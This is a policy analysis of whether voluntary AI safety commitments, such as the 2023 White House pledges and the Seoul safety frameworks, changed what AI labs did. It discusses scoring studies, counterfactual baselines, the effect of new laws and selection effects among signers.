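The scope clause applied only where a commitment mentioned particular AI systems, as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted within days of the July announcement. The promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products, mentioned none, so the clause did not limit it. However, nobody could say what the promise required.

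### A promise without a test and a promise with a date

In both 2023 versions, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Suppose a lab halves its team but gives the remaining staff the power to block any account. The lab could say it had empowered the team, and critics could say it had weakened it. The commitment doesn't specify a minimum budget, a list of powers or a date for comparison, so neither side could show that the other is wrong.

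*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* had to use a test of its own. A company earned the point if it identified such a team and its public documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only two of the sixteen companies passed. The test is sensible, but the companies had never agreed to it, so failing it does not clearly show that a company broke its promise.

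"Protecting children" was just as hard to score. The researchers gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit constructive steps whatever else a company did. Almost any large company can pass under that rule, and a stricter one could have failed most of them, so the score depends very little on the promise itself.

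Anyone can check whether labs kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, which took place in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks from twelve companies but none from six others that had promised one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Those six failures show that labs could break the promise, but not that it led the other twelve to publish, since several labs had published frameworks before Seoul. The promise was also firm only about whether a framework existed by the deadline, so a thin document "focused on severe risks" would have met it.

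### Disagreement between scorers as a measure of vagueness

A promise is probably vague if two careful people disagree about whether a company kept it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives a rough measure of this disagreement. It divides the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on words taken directly from the text. Two researchers independently scored all sixteen companies on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the other 117 before settling the final scores.

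Agreement of 75.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. *Inter- and intraobserver agreement of three classification systems for lateral clavicle fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken collarbones, used the standard formula:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

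Companies earned about 53% of the available points in the final scores. If both scorers had awarded points at random at that rate, they would have agreed about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). Kappa is therefore (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51. The researchers called their agreement substantial, but 0.51 is "moderate" on the scale used in the collarbone study.

The researchers named ambiguity in the commitments as a core source of the disagreement between scorers, but also the varying level of detail in companies' documents. A single average for all 30 indicators can't show which ones caused the disagreement. Two scorers would presumably agree more often about whether a company had a reward scheme for reported flaws than about whether it had "advanced privacy".

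Anyone judging a new pledge can run a more controlled version of this test by giving several people the same clause and the same short file of facts about the lab, then asking each of them separately whether the lab kept its promise. Since they all have the same facts, most of their disagreement will come from the wording of the clause.

### Twelve safety frameworks, scored

Safety frameworks are much longer than the White House commitments, so they have more room to be precise. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. The team scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They supported each score with quotations and reasons, and two other researchers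 reviewed all the scores.

Anthropic came first with 34%, and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The team also calculated what a company would score if, for each criterion, it copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks.

| Dimension | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
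| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Frameworks lost points for leaving out a practice altogether, such as a risk committee, as well as for vagueness, and the criteria were deliberately more demanding than current industry practice. The median score of 18% is therefore not the share of promises that a lab could break. Scores on some individual criteria are a better measure of vagueness. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. None scored above 10% for measurable safeguard standards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round a model's refusals.

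Stelling and colleagues concluded that the vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would decide, assess whether its planned responses were adequate, or tell whether it had kept its word. All three problems matter for additionality. If a framework allows a lab either to release a model or to hold it back, the text is no evidence that the framework made the difference.

These scores are for documents, and a lab's conduct can be better or worse than its document suggests. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also looks at evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling's team attributes the contrast partly to discretionary phrases in Google DeepMind's framework. Ambitious promises may also be easier to make for a company that isn't building the most capable models, because it is under less pressure to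 carry them out. That might help explain G42's third place, though SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as the team disclosed.

### Whether immature science excuses loose wording

Labs have a reasonable defence for vague wording. Nobody knows exactly how to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and a lab that committed to one test in 2023 might have spent years running it after it had stopped being informative. The White House text describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Seoul signers reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework whose main purpose is to help a lab learn. They also mention the argument that rigid commitments can distort a lab's assessment of risk.

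The scores only partly fit the explanation that frameworks are vague because the science is immature. If that were the whole explanation, frameworks should be vague about measurement and firm about everything else. Even the best provisions on analysing risk add up to only 39%, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. Labs were also more precise about protecting their model weights, where they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, than about preventing misuse of their products. But the typical framework was no firmer on governance than on the rest, with a median score of 20%, although the best governance provisions reached 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, even though appointing an auditor doesn't require any new science.

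Some labs have already combined loose methods with firm procedures. Anthropic's 2025 framework based the frequency of its evaluations on both elapsed time and growth in computing power, and Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Either company could improve its tests without changing the schedule. Ten of the twelve labs also scored at least 50% for explaining how they would decide whether to develop or release a model.

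Even the promise about trust and safety teams could have been firm without specifying any tests. For example, a company could have promised that from 1 January 2024 the head of the team would receive all safety results two weeks before a release and could delay the release by 30 days, and that the company would publish each delay. The team could choose its own methods, but the company would break the promise if it withheld the results or released the model during a delay.

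Labs have other reasons to avoid such wording. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful lab at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Better science would not remove this concern. California's SB-53 also gives a large developer's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will", because the developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

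Firm procedures also can't make up for a meaningless threshold. A lab could run its tests on schedule, publish the results, have the right officer sign the decision, and still call a dangerous model acceptable. It would have kept every promise, though outsiders would at least know who made the decision and on what evidence.

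## Establishing what labs would have done anyway

Once the wording of a promise is clear, the next step is to estimate what the lab would have done without it. The evidence comes from what the lab already did, what customers and the public rewarded, and what the law required. The eight White House commitments of July 2023 are a good test case because several signers had already published a lot about their practices.

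### What the signers were already doing

The table compares each commitment with what the signers had done or announced before 21 July 2023, the day the White House published the list. "Restated" means at least one leading signer already did roughly what the commitment describes, or had said it would. "Extended" means a signer already did something narrower. "New" means there is no public evidence that any signer already did it.

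| Commitment | Before 21 July 2023 | Marking | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4, and biosecurity experts tested Anthropic's model | Restated | High for OpenAI and Anthropic, low for the others |
| 2. Information sharing | The government briefed labs on cybersecurity, but labs had no forum just for frontier models | New | Low, because four signers may already have been planning one |
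| 3. Protecting model weights | Almost nothing public | Extended | Very low |
| 4. Rewards for reported flaws | OpenAI paid for reports of security flaws, but not of unsafe behaviour | Extended | Medium |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | An industry standard existed, and Google and Microsoft had announced plans to label images | Restated | High for images, low for audio |
| 6. Capability reports | OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4's abilities, limits and dangers | Restated | High for OpenAI, medium for the others |
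| 7. Research on societal risks | Anthropic published research on harmful outputs and gave some outside researchers access to its model | Restated | High, partly because the promise is so vague |
| 8. Help with society's greatest challenges | Google was building models for medicine and cybersecurity | Restated | High for Google |

Five of the eight commitments count as restatements of existing practice, though not necessarily for every lab. A promise that described what OpenAI already did could have been entirely new for Inflection, which had a much thinner public record.

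The evidence is best for red-teaming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, eleven months before the pledge. The White House text names five areas that deserve "significant attention", and OpenAI had covered all of them:

- **Weapons:** Testers compared GPT-4 with search engines and found that it could save several hours of research on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.
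- **Cyberattacks:** Outside security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them.
- **Use of tools:** One tester connected GPT-4 to a chemical catalogue and other tools, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug.
- **Self-replication:** The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and found it ineffective.
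- **Societal risks:** OpenAI looked for bias and stereotypes in the model's answers.

The commitment matches OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 so closely that its drafters may have worked from that example. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never saw the version that OpenAI released, but the White House text doesn't require either, so OpenAI could have kept its promise by repeating what it did for GPT-4. However, the commitment also covers every major release within scope, and the testing of GPT-4 is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done anyway for later models.

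OpenAI's account of GPT-4 also covers most of what the sixth commitment requires, including the model's limitations, its biases and the results of adversarial testing. Other signers were publishing similar documents. Anthropic released a model card (a short report on a model's abilities and limits) with Claude 2 on 11 July, and Meta released Llama 2 a week later with a paper describing the company's red-teaming.

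### Dates that mislead

On 21 July, anyone judging Anthropic by its published papers would have thought that expert red-teaming was new to the company. Its main paper on red-teaming was *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which describes almost 39,000 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant "behave badly". The White House text asks for "independent domain experts", but these were ordinary online workers, and the researchers did not know what expertise they had.

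Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) five days after the pledge, but it describes more than 150 hours of testing by biosecurity experts over the previous six months, so the work began well before the pledge. Evidence from outside the company supports this. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, Casagrande says that the biosecurity firm's work for AI developers dates to February 2023 and that Anthropic made the first approach.

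Anthropic was already doing this testing before it made the pledge, so the commitment is marked "restated". The pledge may still have affected how much testing Anthropic did afterwards, because the July post announced that the company was scaling the work up. But Anthropic also wrote that it had been "pleased to advocate for" the commitments. Since it lobbied for a promise it was already keeping, it would probably have continued testing anyway.

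A document can also contain material added after its original date. OpenAI submitted the first version of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) on 15 March 2023 and revised it five times, most recently in March 2024. The current system card mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released after the pledge. The later edits don't change the marking here, because newspapers were already reporting ARC's tests in March 2023. Still, anyone using a lab's document as evidence of earlier practice should find the earliest version.

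Published scores of the signers' performance have a related problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company that signed in July could earn a point for something it did in February. That is reasonable in a study of compliance, but it means a high score is not evidence that the company changed what it does.

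### Labels, bounties and the less visible promises

The promise to mark AI-generated images followed years of work. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2021) to write a standard for recording where a piece of media came from. C2PA (2022) released version 1.0 the following January. At its annual conference in May 2023, Google (2023) promised to attach identifying metadata to all of its AI-generated images and to build watermarking into its models from the start. Microsoft announced on 23 May that it would attach digitally signed labels under the C2PA standard, according to IPTC (2023), which sets metadata standards for the news industry. Midjourney and Shutterstock had also announced labels, and neither ever signed the White House commitments.

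Google launched SynthID, an invisible watermark for images, on 29 August 2023, as Gowal and Kohli describe in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (2023). Axios' *Google debuts a new way to watermark AI-generated images* (2023) noted that Google had pledged to the White House in July to adopt watermarking. The pledge probably did not produce SynthID, because Google had already promised watermarking ten weeks earlier. The launch also came less than six weeks after the pledge, which is probably too little time to invent and launch such a tool.

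Companies may act on a pledge before they make it, which economists call anticipation. Ee and O'Brien mention that Vice President Harris met the heads of leading labs in May 2023. The meeting was on 4 May, just before Google's announcement, so the companies may already have known what sort of promises the White House wanted. If government pressure led to the May announcements, treating them as the baseline hides some of the pledge's effect, and the cut-off date should be earlier. Moving it to the start of May would weaken the case for calling the fifth commitment restated, although the C2PA standard would still predate the cut-off. It would make no difference to OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, which started months earlier.

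Under the White House text, companies can either reward people for reporting "unsafe behaviors" or include AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme. On 11 April 2023, OpenAI (2023) began paying between $200 and $20,000 for reports of security flaws. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* quotes the rules, which excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and "getting the model to tell you how to do bad things". The first option goes further than this programme, but OpenAI had arguably met the second three months before it signed.

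The stronger version seems to have had little effect. OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems on 25 March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), 32 months after the pledge, and a lab acting on a promise would normally move sooner. The bounty still excluded general jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties on particular harms, such as help with biological weapons.

The last two commitments are so broad that almost any large lab was already keeping them. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* dates its access scheme for outside safety researchers to 2022. It also lists six internal teams that work on safety-related research, but the page is later than the pledge and doesn't give their start dates, so the list can't show what Anthropic was already doing. For the commitment on society's greatest challenges, the White House text gives early cancer detection and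 combating cyber threats as examples. Google had already presented a security model and a medical model in its May 2023 keynote, and it hoped to extend the medical model to reading mammograms.

Hardly anything is public about how the signers protected their model weights before the pledge. The government had already given leading labs cybersecurity briefings, according to a White House adviser cited by Ee and O'Brien, so officials at least thought the labs' security could be improved. The labs promised insider-threat detection "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property", which ties the commitment to whatever a lab already did for its trade secrets. Classifying this commitment as "Extended" is little more than a guess. Labs have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, so a lack of documents is weak evidence. A missing capability report means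 more, because a report that nobody outside the lab can read doesn't fulfil the promise.

### What customers and public opinion already rewarded

We can better predict whether a lab will continue a practice if we know the lab's reasons for it. A practice that earns money will probably continue, but one that depends on a few worried employees might not.

Reporting what a model can do is close to advertising. All sixteen signers did it, which the researchers who scored them attributed to market forces. Market forces also favor some safety work. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding false statements in open-ended answers, and it was far less likely to comply with requests for disallowed content. Customers want both improvements. A bank, for example, doesn't want its chatbot to invent facts or insult people. Labs also had reasons to work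 on security without a commitment, since bug bounties were already common in the software industry and a leak of customers' data can be very expensive.

Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is a harder case. Few customers would pay more for a model because virologists had spent 150 hours red-teaming it. The lab has some interest in avoiding a catastrophe, which would ruin its reputation and probably bring strict laws, but most of the harm would fall on other people. Red-teaming therefore needs two baselines, a high one for tests that improve the product and a lower one for tests that mainly protect the public.

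Insurers can also affect the baseline. In shipping and construction, for example, they charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them. Insurers showed little sign of doing anything similar for frontier models in July 2023, so they probably had almost no effect on the baseline then. If they begin to require outside testing for cover, a lab that promises such testing will mostly be promising what it would need to do anyway to stay insured.

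Here is a rough way to combine these reasons. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that a lab's existing habits alone would keep a practice going, and a 0.5 chance that demand from customers alone would. If the two are independent, the practice stops only when both fail:

**Baseline = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.80**

In this invented case, a pledge can add at most 0.20. Suppose a new law has a 0.9 chance of being enough on its own. The baseline rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.98, and the most a pledge can add falls to 0.02, so a single law can make a useful pledge nearly redundant. This calculation tends to make the baseline too high, because real reasons are rarely independent. A lab's habits, for example, often exist because customers want them.

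### How law moves the baseline

In July 2023, no US federal law required a lab to red-team a model before release or publish a report on its dangers. General laws, such as those against discrimination and fraud, did apply, but most of the commitments on the White House list went beyond legal requirements. Those requirements have since changed, and one of the changes was later reversed.

| Law | Dates | Relevant duties | White House commitments it overlaps |
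|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, protection of weights and red-teaming results | 1, 2 and 3 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 | All providers must document their models. Providers of the most capable ones must also test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models | 1, 2, 3 and part of 6 |
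| California's SB-53 | Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents | 2, 3 and 6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours | 2, 3 and part of 6 |

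The overlaps are partial. For instance, reporting an incident to a state government is only one kind of information sharing, and none of these laws requires labs to tell their competitors what they learn about risks.

Each law also applies only above a threshold. The executive order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which few if any public models had reached when the order ended. It set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024). California's SB-53 also uses 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, so its strictest rules apply to smaller models than California's do.

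The executive order shows why a baseline needs a date. In July 2023, a promise to give the US government red-teaming results went beyond the law. From early 2024, when the reporting duties began, it mostly restated the law for any lab with a large enough model. After the repeal in January 2025, no US law required labs to share these results. The order required labs to report tests but never to run them, so a promise to run them went beyond the law throughout.

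When companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, no law in force required it. Since January 2026, SB-53 has required every large developer it covers to publish one. If one of these developers announces in December 2026 that it will publish a framework, it is promising to obey the law, though a smaller lab that makes the same announcement may still be promising more than the law requires.

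SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework but lets each one decide how strict it should be. For example, one lab could write that it will consider outside testing, while another writes that outsiders will test every model for four weeks before release. California can penalise the second lab for skipping the testing, but the law didn't require that promise. A voluntary commitment to publish a framework therefore no longer goes beyond what these labs would have done anyway, though a commitment to four weeks of outside testing might.

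The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act also binds companies that declined to sign the Code, such as Meta, so a lab that signs is mostly choosing how to meet its legal duties. Signing might still change what a lab does where the Code specifies something the lab would not have done to comply by another route, such as outside evaluation of its most capable models. The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. That duty began in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market, so the fifth White House commitment now largely restates EU law.

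A legal duty doesn't make it certain that a lab would have acted without a voluntary commitment. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Those rules deserved some weight during that year, but less than they do now that a fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. And a lab could in principle test only the models it sells in Europe, though it would be odd to red-team a model for one market and then sell it untested in another.

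Several promises still go beyond US law. SB-53 makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't make them hire any. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require labs to test their models, publish summaries and have at least one independent evaluator review the findings, as Quartz (2026) reported. If Congress passed it, a promise of outside review would lose most of its value as evidence that a lab was going further than it had to. The same would not be true of rewards for reporting unsafe behaviour, which none of these laws requires. (Earlier pledges may have helped bring some of these laws about, which would be a separate effect.)

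### When the past is the wrong baseline

So far, the main reason to call a commitment "restated" has been that labs were already doing what it asked. A serious objection is that a pledge can sustain an old practice that competition would otherwise have ended. On this view, the table's markings show what was new in July 2023, but not what the pledge achieved.

The objection is plausible. In the system card that describes its outside testing, OpenAI warned that racing between developers could lead to "a decline in safety standards", and gave this as one reason it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. It had also asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up the race, and one suggestion was to wait another six months, but OpenAI still launched in March 2023. A lab that thinks its rivals are about to overtake it will find it hard to justify even the six months that OpenAI spent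 on safety work.

Testing also takes more time when a lab releases models more often. At 150 hours of expert time per model for biology alone, a lab that releases six models a year needs 900 hours, and it may also have to delay all six launches. A lab could quite easily promise to test "all major public releases" in a year when it releases few models, then find the promise hard to keep when it releases many.

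The opposite mistake is to credit a pledge with a practice that was spreading anyway. For example, Midjourney and Shutterstock announced image labels without signing a pledge. Anyone who attributes the whole change in signers' labels between 2022 and 2024 to the White House pledge is also crediting it with the results of years of work on the C2PA standard.

Both mistakes come from ignoring drift, which is the change that would have happened without the pledge:

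**Effect = observed change − drift**

The numbers below are invented. They give the share of major models for which labs carry out each practice.

| | Outside testing | Image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Two years later, with the pledge | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Observed change | −0.05 | +0.60 |
| Two years later, without the pledge | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Drift | −0.30 | +0.50 |
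| Effect of the pledge | +0.25 | +0.10 |

The pledge prevented most of the decline in outside testing that would otherwise have occurred, but testing still became slightly less common, so a journalist could fairly report that labs were backsliding. Labels became four times as common, but the pledge caused only a sixth of the increase. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore wrongly rank the promise on labels as more effective than the promise on testing.

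Any lab that changed nothing can say it would have cut its safety work if it hadn't signed, just as any wind-farm developer could name a barrier. This argument from deterioration therefore needs evidence, such as signs that the practice had become more expensive or that similar labs without the promise had dropped it. Better evidence would be what the lab did with safety work it had never promised. If it cut its unpromised research by half and left its promised red-teaming alone, the promise probably protected the red-teaming, unless the red-teaming was more useful to the business.

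Some practices are more likely to decline than others. Capability reports and image labels are fairly cheap, visible to customers, and easy for other companies to copy, so their baselines will probably rise over time. Long delays before a launch are expensive and hardly any customers notice them, so a lab in a hurry is likely to cut them.

Competition gives labs a reason to do less testing for biological weapons risk, but better models make the danger harder to ignore. Casagrande's team tried to measure how that danger changes between versions of a model by asking each version more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, and found that earlier versions were significantly less able to answer them. Casagrande added that a study one year earlier would probably have concluded that the risk was low. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that three leading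 developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Some of that would surely have happened without any promise made in 2023, since the labs could see what their models could do.

The baseline for this practice is therefore better given as a range than a single number. Someone who thinks the growing danger would have kept a lab testing might put it at 0.90, while someone more worried about competition might put it at 0.60. The lab's own history can't narrow that range much further, because the disagreement is about what the lab would have done later if it hadn't signed.

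## Did signing the 2023 White House commitments make a difference

Since a lab's own history leaves it uncertain what the lab would have done without signing, another approach is to compare what signers did next with what companies that signed later or not at all did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most complete record of the signers' behavior. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all sixteen signers for it. Their scores are useful for judging whether companies complied, but they are poor evidence that signing changed anything. Researchers who studied similar pledges on pollution could compare thousands of factories and still disagreed about whether the pledges made a difference.

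### How the sixteen companies scored

A company earned a point on each of the 30 indicators if its own public documents showed, by 31 December 2024, that it was doing what the indicator described. Wang's team ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. In the version published in the proceedings of the 2025 AIES conference on AI ethics, the mean score was 53.3%. (The abstract of that version says 54%, and a longer version online says 52.3%.)

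OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). IBM scored 53%, and Nvidia and Salesforce 50%. Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored between 37% and 47%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. OpenAI missed five of the 30 points, including those for detecting insider threats and for empowering its trust and safety team.

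Adding up the points for each company gives the averages below. Apple counts only in the first column, because it signed in 2024.

| Commitment | All sixteen | July 2023 signers | September 2023 signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| 2. Information sharing | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| 3. Protecting model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| 4. Rewards for reported flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
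| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 6. Capability reports | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| 8. Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall | 53% | 69% | 45% |

Companies scored lowest on average for protecting model weights, and this average is also the least certain. The abstract gives 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three points in the longer version's score table but is listed in the text among eleven companies with none. Some of the low scorers largely don't build models, so a promise to protect weights made little sense for them.

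The score for rewarding people who report flaws is arguably too low. Companies could keep this promise in either of two ways, but Wang's team scored each as a separate indicator. Adobe, which only added its AI systems to an existing bounty, therefore received half marks for a promise it had kept. If either option is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept the promise, which is 50% rather than 34%. That is still a weak result for a practice that companies normally advertise to attract reports.

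Scorers with different standards reached different verdicts on the same promise. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told Transformer in July 2024 that OpenAI had broken the commitment because its bug bounty excluded problems with its models (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). Wang's team, using evidence up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI both points for the commitment.

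### Points that required no change

The search for evidence covered documents dating back to January 2023, and sometimes earlier. Meta earned two points based on documents from 2022, one about a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and the other about a free deep learning course.

Some points required no action. Eight of the companies received all four points for marking AI-generated images and audio because they don't make models that generate either. Every company also earned a point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group with more than 200 members, most of which never signed the commitments. Apple joined when the consortium launched in February 2024, five months before signing the commitments.

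Wang's team awarded 48 of its 256 points, almost one in five, for having nothing to mark or for joining the consortium. These points matter most for low scorers such as Inflection, which earned five of its eleven points this way.

The scoring method also relies on disclosure, which could hide real changes. A company that did something without disclosing it scored zero, even though only the sixth commitment obliges companies to publish anything. Meta, for example, got no point for saying it intended to detect insider threats, because it gave no evidence that it had started. The pledge may therefore have changed undisclosed practices more than the scores reflect. A company could also raise its score by publishing what it had always done. Wang's team praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments with its actions, and such a page makes it easier to award points whether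 the actions are old or new.

OpenAI's score on one indicator suggests that it did worse at reporting its models' limitations after signing than before. In March 2023, four months before it promised to publish such information, it described GPT-4's limitations at length. Wang's team judged each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, and OpenAI failed the indicator. The pledge might still have slowed a decline, but it didn't guarantee that OpenAI would keep up its earlier practice.

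The commitments are more likely to have changed whether companies share non-public information with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic earned this point through agreements that give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The institute didn't exist when they signed the commitments in July 2023, so neither company could already have been giving it access. But fourteen other companies made the same promise without earning the point, so signing was not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic might also have let the institute test their models once it existed, even without an earlier pledge.

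Wang's team did not claim to have measured whether the commitments changed what companies did. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the companies changed their actions "relative to what they may have done" without the commitment.

### What the companies said after a year

For an article in July 2024, a year after the companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers how they had met each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang's team, Heikkilä found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing, rewards for reported flaws and public reporting.

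Wang's team say their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. Heikkilä relied on short answers from companies that could choose their best examples, while Wang's team read hundreds of documents but could not ask about anything unpublished. The scores on capability reports look better than Heikkilä's account, but the verdict depends on which part of the promise is assessed. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, while far fewer published safety evaluations.

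The companies' answers can't show what caused the work, though, since a company could describe red-teaming or labelling plans that predated the pledge. A journalist who asks only what a company has done will get a list of activities. To find out whether the pledge led to any of them, the journalist would also have to ask when the company approved each one, what it would have lost by stopping, and which plans changed after it signed.

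Companies can also judge their own compliance generously. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publicly releasing material about its models, but Wang's team didn't count this because the material was already public. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, but its documents didn't say that the bounty covered AI. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that even when companies described their red-teaming as comprehensive, outsiders didn't know exactly what the companies had tested for or what they had found.

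### The gap between early and late signers

The July signers averaged 69.0% and the September signers 44.6%. A lobbyist for voluntary commitments could present this as proof that the pledge works, since the companies that signed first ended up doing more. A much likelier explanation is a selection effect, meaning a difference that comes from who signs and not from signing. The two add together:

**Observed gap = effect of signing + selection effect**

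Suppose signers arrange outside tests for 80% of their models and non-signers for 40%. If signers would have arranged them for 70% without the pledge, signing accounts for 10 points of the gap, and the other 30 come from differences between the companies that chose to sign and those that didn't. The observed gap is 40 points whatever signers would have done without the pledge, so we can't tell from it how much difference signing made.

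Wang's team scored no companies that had refused to sign, so the closest comparison their data allows is between companies that signed in July and those that signed 53 days later, in September. If those extra days explained the 24-point gap between the two groups' scores, and companies kept improving at that rate, a company that started from zero would reach 100% in just over seven months, but no company had a perfect score after seventeen months.

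Seven leading AI companies agreed a list of promises with the White House in July 2023, and a more mixed group, including Adobe and IBM, later accepted nearly the same list. Wang's team considered whether the July signers did better because they had more time to publish documents. Both groups had more than 15 months, however, so the team suggested instead that the July signers' business practices fit the commitments better. The July signers would be expected to do better on the list even if nobody had signed anything.

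Inflection's score supports this explanation. Inflection signed in July but scored 37%, below the September average, though it is an unusual case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. The other six July signers averaged 74%, and were also the six companies that had joined the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, by the end of 2024. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 41%.

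Part of the gap between forum members and non-members comes from the scoring. Members earned two points for membership, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap falls from 33.7 points to 30.5. The rest probably exists because forum members are mostly large frontier companies, with more models to test and more staff to write reports.

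The biggest gap between July and September signers is in rewards for reported flaws, with 71% for July signers and 6% for September signers. Google, Meta and Microsoft had been paying outsiders to report software flaws since the early 2010s, so they only had to add their AI products to existing schemes. The smallest gap is in marking audio and images, where many companies got points because they had none to mark.

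### When companies promised to cut pollution

Environmental researchers have dealt with selection effects in voluntary programmes for decades. In *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Harrison describes three tests of increasing difficulty. The easiest is whether behaviour changed after a reference year, the next is whether it changed more than it would have without the programme, and the hardest is whether the programme did better than a law would have. Harrison warns that people who stop at the easiest test tend to overstate what a programme achieved.

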